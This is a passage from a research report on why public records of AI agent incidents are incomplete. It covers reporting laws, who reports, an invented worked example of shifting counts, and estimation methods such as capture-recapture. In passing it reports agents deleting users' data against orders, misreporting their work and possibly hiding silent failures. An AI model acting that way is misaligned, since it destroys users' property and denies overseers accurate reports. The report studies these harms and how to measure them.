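Company disclosures also depend heavily on which companies choose to write about their failures. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an AI agent search public documents for incidents described in enough detail to assess. Of the 24 it found, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its new models) and three from a single OpenAI blog post. METR believes most occurred in real use. A company that publishes nothing would have a count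 of zero, so the counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

Financial filings add very little to the public record. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%) in those filings. For 67% of system failures, the filings disclosed the general type of risk, but someone who reads that AI may fail doesn't learn that an agent deleted a customer's data. The study excludes private companies, which at the time included OpenAI.

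### Whether the law requires a report

If an agent running on a leading AI model permanently deleted a salon's client list, the laws most often mentioned in this context would almost certainly not require anyone to report it.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Does the client list count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of AI for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Serious incidents | No, because building a booking site is not a high-risk use |
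| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | The provider of the model | Serious incidents | Almost certainly not, because the loss is too small |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |

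The EU rule for general-purpose models comes closest to covering the loss of business data. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, along with deaths, serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that business data is property, but losing one salon's client list would hardly count as serious harm. The argument would be much stronger if the same fault had erased the records of thousands of businesses.

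California's law has a higher threshold, counting loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent could ignore a direct order and erase all of a small company's data without reaching either threshold. The state laws apply only to companies that develop frontier models, so they would not normally cover an app builder that runs on someone else's model.

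Even a mandatory report might never become public. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, neither of which has to publish them, and that the two state laws don't require public disclosure either.

These laws may also not cover much stranger events than a deleted client list. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, as saying that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki incident. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

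European data protection law may apply to the salon, because a client list contains personal data. If the loss puts clients at risk, the owner may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. This duty falls on the owner, not the AI company, and authorities do not normally publish these notices.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymized database at NIST, the US standards agency. The database would resemble NASA's system for collecting aviation safety reports. Only the database is likely to receive the salon owner's case, and the owner would have to know that it exists.

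Several of the people who wrote the report work in insurance, an industry that would benefit from shared data on losses. Insurance claims could eventually become another source of incident reports. But according to Trout and colleagues, ordinary cyber and liability policies now cover most of the risk from agents without pricing it. An insurer might therefore pay for a lost database without recording that an agent deleted it.

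### Who is behind a typical report

None of these sources appears to publish the occupations of the people who report incidents. The counts from the AI Incident Database show only how much its contributors submit. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames and display names to protect privacy, so their description of X users applies to the platform as a whole. Any profile of the typical reporter is therefore an inference from how the sources work and from the best-known cases.

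The person who first makes an incident public probably works in or near the software industry, uses agents often and writes in English. They have lost something whose absence is obvious, already suspect the agent, and can show its messages in a screenshot. No employer or contract prevents them from talking about it, and they have followers or know a forum where people will be interested. Someone else, who read about the case in the news, usually submits it to a database.

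Several well-known people who reported incidents fit this profile. Lemkin runs a community for founders of software businesses, Jer Crane of PocketOS runs a software company, and Shambaugh maintains a programming library. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* includes an example from Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, in which an agent left a computer unusable. These cases may be well known partly because the people who reported them are, so they can't show how many less prominent people also report incidents.

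Whether an incident becomes public probably depends less on the user's ability to read code than on having an audience and being confident that the agent was to blame. Lemkin worked as a non-programmer would, but he had both. Many programmers are missing from the record. An engineer who loses a file at work may restore it from version history in a minute and never mention it, or may have signed an agreement that forbids discussing it.

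Non-programmers are most likely to report an incident when an agent destroys something they know well, as with the law professor's lecture notes. The professor could explain the loss without technical language. A non-programmer whose app has a weakened login has no comparable loss to describe, and a security researcher who finds the flaw may not know whether the app's maker can read code. A database could test this pattern by asking each first-hand reporter whether they can read the code their agent writes.

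## How a change in who uses agents changes the count

The number of public incident reports depends partly on who uses agents. If many more people without programming skills start using them, the incident record will change even if the agents don't. A hair salon owner may post about a client list that disappears, but won't post about a login check that stops working without the owner noticing.

### From sessions to public records

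For one group of users and one kind of failure, the expected number of recorded incidents is

R = S × m × n × b × p

S is the number of sessions, or exposure, and m is the rate of misbehavior per session. The other three factors are the chances that the user notices it (n), that a user who notices blames the agent (b), and that a user who blames the agent makes a report that enters the public record (p). Adding up the groups gives the total. The three chances are a shorter version of the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe.

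The numbers in this example are invented. Readers, who read the agent's code, have 100 million sessions in each of two periods. Non-readers, who can't read it, go from 20 million sessions to 200 million. Each kind of failure happens once per 1,000 sessions in both groups and both periods, so the number of failures of each kind rises from 120,000 to 300,000, a factor of 2.5.

| | Notice | Blame the agent | Report publicly | Records, period 1 | Records, period 2 |
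|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failures, readers | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 240 | 240 |
| Silent failures, non-readers | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 3 | 30 |
| **Silent failures, total** | | | | **243** | **270** |
| Visible deletions, readers | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 855 | 855 |
| Visible deletions, non-readers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 288 | 2,880 |
| **Visible deletions, total** | | | | **1,143** | **3,735** |

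Records of silent failures grow by a factor of only 1.1, while records of deletions grow by a factor of 3.3. Silent failures fall from 17.5% of the record to 6.7%. The agents behave the same way in both periods, but someone who saw only the record might conclude that they had become more accident-prone and less likely to hide problems.

The 0.3 chance for readers is not far from the 39% of planted silent defects that Python users fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. No study gives values for the other chances, so the example illustrates how a record can shift but can't be used to estimate how much the real one has shifted.

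### When the pattern reverses

Multiplying the three chances gives the probability that a single failure becomes a public record. Records grow faster than failures if this probability is higher in the group that is growing. For deletions, the probability is 0.0144 for non-readers and 0.00855 for readers, mainly because non-readers in the example are twice as likely to report publicly. The two probabilities would be equal if non-readers' chance of reporting were about 0.012, slightly above the readers' 0.01.

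The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Growth in failures | Records | Growth in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions: non-readers report as often as readers (0.01) | 2.5 times | 999 to 2,295 | 2.3 times |
| Deletions: agents delete half as often in period 2 | 1.25 times | 1,143 to 1,868 | 1.6 times |
| Silent failures: a new tool in period 2 raises non-readers' chance of noticing to 0.5 and of blaming the agent to 0.8 | 2.5 times | 243 to 1,040 | 4.3 times |
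| Silent failures: programmers stop reading the code in half of the readers' sessions in period 2 | 2.5 times | 243 to 162 | 0.7 times |

The new tool, which might for example compare the agent's reports with its logs, reverses the shift toward accidents because records of silent failures now grow faster than records of deletions. It would help users but also make the agents look much worse.

The last row assumes that programmers who stop reading notice silent failures as rarely as non-readers but still blame the agent 80% of the time. Recorded failures then fall by a third, while actual failures more than double. Professionals' habits could therefore affect the record of silent failures more than the arrival of non-programmers does.

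The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. If each group is equally willing to report both kinds of failure, the direction depends only on how likely each group is to notice each kind and blame the agent. In the example, non-readers are 84% as likely as readers to do so for a deletion, but only 6% as likely for a silent failure. The record would shift toward deletions as long as the first percentage is higher than the second.

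The example also assumes that agents misbehave equally often for both groups, which may be wrong. When Deng and colleagues had an agent rebuild insecure features, the flaws returned more often after detailed technical requests than after short ones. If the rates differ, a change in users also changes how often agents misbehave overall.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to tell whether AI is becoming more harmful or only more widely used. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The next step is to estimate total harm H and exposure E in two periods. The change in harm per unit of exposure is then

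(H₂ / H₁) ÷ (E₂ / E₁)

A trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. The remaining label is "unclassifiable".

Self-driving vehicles make a good test case because US companies must report certain crashes. Reports nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the miles driven more than tripled, from about 57 million to 187 million. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. After allowing for errors in the estimates, the researchers put the probability that the trend is "mitigating" at 91%.

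They justify comparing periods by arguing that stable biases cancel out. Let H₁ and H₂ be the total harms in the two periods. If the available data captures the same share c of harms in both, recorded harm grows by a factor of cH₂ / cH₁, which equals the true growth H₂ / H₁, however small c is.

This argument fails when the mix of users changes, because c then changes even if each person notices and reports failures exactly as before. In the example, the share of silent failures that enter the record falls from 0.20% to 0.09%. An analyst who measured harm by the records would divide the growth in recorded silent failures (a factor of 1.1) by the growth in sessions (a factor of 2.5), get 0.44, and label silent failures "mitigating". The same calculation for deletions gives 1.3, which the analyst would label "escalating". Both labels are wrong because the rate of failure per session is the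 same in both periods.

Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases only as a lower limit on harm and use better data where it exists. Researchers studying agents that delete data or misreport their work are more likely to have to rely on incident reports.

Their method also offers a partial solution. An analyst could ask a separate question about each group, such as how many non-programmers lose data per million sessions. The bias within each group may be stable enough to cancel out even if the overall bias is not. This would require sorting both sessions and reports by whether the user can read code, which no public source seems to do.

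### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

A method called capture-recapture estimates how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count animals, and *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies it to deaths that appear in one or both of two sources. The basic formula is

estimated total = (list 1 × list 2) ÷ overlap

Suppose a search of X finds 60 deletions, a search of a support forum finds 40, and 12 appear in both. The X search found 12 of the forum's 40 cases, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all deletions, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200. The two lists contain 88 different cases, so an estimated 112 are missing from both.

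This works only if a case's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other, every case has the same chance of being found, and the researcher matches duplicates correctly. Public incident lists break the first condition. A journalist may find a story on X, and a database contributor may then find it in the journalist's article. If such copying raised the overlap from 12 to 24, the estimated total would fall to 100. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that such links make estimates too low and recommends using at least three lists.

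*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of agent incidents, has the same problem. It gathered 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of sources and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the duplicates as the overlap that the formula needs, because the sources overlap and were not a random sample.

Even perfect lists would miss any failure that nobody could notice. Suppose there are 800 undetectable silent failures in addition to the 200 deletions. The lists would still contain 60, 40 and 12 cases, and the estimate would still be 200. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) shows that very different hidden populations can fit the same lists equally well. It suggests estimating only the "observable population", meaning cases whose chance of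 being recorded is above some threshold. For agents, this could give a useful estimate of how many deletions people notice but don't publicize, but it would leave out most silent failures in non-programmers' apps.

The method may work better with computer records than with people's reports. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions, repeatedly interrupted the logging, and then estimated the total number of actions from two logs and a record of what the agents left behind, including changed data and sent messages. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. Another 23 runs failed technical checks, many probably because the laptop running them had gone to sleep or was on battery power.

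With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, because the same interruptions affected both logs. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final data. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, and nothing in the result revealed the problem. A platform could use this method to estimate how many actions its logs had missed, but it would first have to check how those logs could fail.

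### Few serious reports as evidence of safety

People often infer that agents must be fairly safe because millions of people use them and serious incidents seldom become public. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely an incident is to be reported.

In the invented example, about one in 70 deletions among non-readers becomes a public record, compared with one in 6,700 silent failures. By a common rule of thumb, finding no records is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected number of up to three. If there were no records of either kind, there could therefore still have been up to about 210 deletions and 20,000 silent failures.

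The inference is therefore most convincing for harms that many people would notice. If agents often shut down services with thousands of customers, the public would probably hear about many of those cases. The inference is much weaker for stolen data or disabled backups, which can be just as serious.

Trout and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument. Their incident index combines news reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as those about banned accounts. Between 2023 and 2025, it grew by a factor of 3.8, while their index of AI use grew by a factor of 19. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, which they see as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable.

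They call this conclusion "directional but not definitive". Their data covers only three years, failures inside companies often stay private, and they suspect that underreporting is growing. Much of the index also measures misuse by people, so it doesn't directly track agent misbehavior.

The whole decline would disappear if incidents in 2025 were only about a fifth as likely to enter the data as in 2023. In the invented example, the change in users makes a silent failure a little less than half as likely to be recorded. A similar change could therefore explain part of an 80% decline, but other changes in reporting would have to explain the rest. The only comparison of incidents and use within a single company shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation figures grew 5.1 times while daily messages grew 5.8 times, so the ratio fell by 12.5%.

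News reports about self-driving cars can track official reports badly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing these cars. The monthly correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The database recorded no incidents in more than half of the months, although California received at least one collision report every month.

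Part of this mismatch is expected because California also collects reports of minor collisions that no journalist would cover. But Abraham and colleagues found that the database also missed several major changes in the official data. They label harms with no known cases "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn that this category reflects the limits of detection and reporting. Coding agents have no equivalent of California's collision reports to show how many incidents the news has missed.

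### Rising reports as evidence of misalignment

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a rise in reports as proof that agents are becoming more misaligned. In the example, records of deletions more than triple without any change in the agents. They would still grow by a factor of 1.6 if agents became half as likely to delete something.

A change in users may not explain the 4.9-fold rise that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X, because their method probably left out many non-programmers. Growth in the use of agents is a more likely partial explanation, but they had no data on it.

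*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) measures how often agents departed from what developers wanted, per user message, in 20,574 real coding sessions. This rate fell significantly between February 2025 and April 2026. That period includes all five months of the X study, so reports of scheming-related incidents were rising while ordinary departures were becoming less frequent.

The two findings are compatible, because the study of sessions also counts common faults such as misunderstood requests and faulty code. These faults could become less frequent while rarer, covert behavior becomes more common. The study also covers only developers' sessions, so it doesn't show whether the rate fell for non-programmers.

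A database's sources can also create the appearance of a trend. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, 179 of the 202 records of attacks, attempted attacks and accidental failures involved actual harm, but only five of the 285 records from security disclosures and research demonstrations did. The percentage of harmful incidents therefore depends heavily on how many security researchers contribute. Among generative systems that took an action themselves, 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems involved harm, compared with 8% for assistants. Kumar and colleagues don't treat this as evidence that autonomy causes harm, because the records for autonomous systems and assistants come from different kinds of sources.

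Even an accurate count of deletions wouldn't show why agents delete things, so it is evidence about misalignment only if someone has also investigated the causes.

Misalignment could also get worse while reports fall. Suppose agents become better at hiding silent failures in the second period of the example, and both groups become only a third as likely to notice them. The number of records would fall from 270 to 90. Someone who used reports to measure the problem would wrongly conclude that it had eased.

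### Whether non-programmers add warnings

Non-programmers could make the public record more useful. They may have no backup, nobody to help them privately and no employer that forbids them to talk about a loss. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms most likely to enter an incident database include dramatic, consumer-facing ones with individual, vocal victims. A family that loses 15 years of photos fits this description better than a software company that loses a test server.

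But Mengesha and colleagues also expect records to favor victims with resources and harms that are clearly AI's fault. Many non-programmers will have neither an audience nor a log that proves what happened, so others may dismiss their reports as user error.

In the example, non-readers report deletions twice as often as readers. If databases and journalists accepted every report from readers but rejected about 40% of those from non-readers, the two groups would add about the same number of records per deletion. If they rejected more than that, records would grow more slowly than deletions, but they would still grow. Even if 90% of non-readers' reports were rejected, the total would rise from 884 to 1,143.

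Non-programmers therefore seem more likely to add warnings about visible deletions, because the group is large and new, and reports will increase even if only a small share of its members post. They probably won't add many warnings about silent failures, since most of them would have nothing to report. Developers may also learn little from a thousand posts about empty folders if none includes the commands that emptied them.

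### Data that would decide these questions

The most useful data would come from failures found without relying on the user. A platform could check a random sample of sessions against its logs to identify deletions and false reports. It could then ask the affected users whether they can read code, whether they had noticed the problem, what they thought had caused it, and whom they had told. This would measure every factor in the formula, with the platform's session counts as the exposure.

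Such a study would still miss failures that leave no sign in the logs. Plant-capture could help to directly measure how often users notice failures. *Plant-Capture Methods for Estimating Population Size from Uncertain Plant Captures* (2024) describes how researchers add known cases to a population and estimate the total from the share of them that a count captures. With users' consent to a study, a platform could plant harmless failures in test projects. If non-programmers noticed six of 100 planted failures and 30 real ones of the same kind, the estimated number of real failures would be 30 ÷ 0.06, or 500. The planted failures would have to be about as hard to notice as the real ones, and users who expected a test might look more carefully than usual.

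*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends that researchers work with companies that use AI to obtain their private audit data. It also recommends logging near misses, which are failures caught before they take effect. If deletions fell, these logs would show whether agents were attempting fewer of them or safeguards were blocking more.

Without such data, researchers can only calculate how wrong the public record might be. Suppose the record contains 100 incidents, 80 of them deletions. If half of all incidents are missing from it, the true share of deletions could be from 40% to 90%. If nine in ten are missing, the share could be from 8% to 98%.

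Sorting reports and sessions by user group would help a great deal in explaining a change in the total. In the invented example, readers produce 2.4 records of silent failures per million sessions in both periods, and non-readers produce 0.15. Because neither rate changes, the change in the total comes from the mix of users. If agents had become worse, the rate would probably have risen in both groups. A fall in both rates would be harder to interpret, because agents could have become safer or their failures harder to notice. Planted failures could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether users had become less likely to notice failures.
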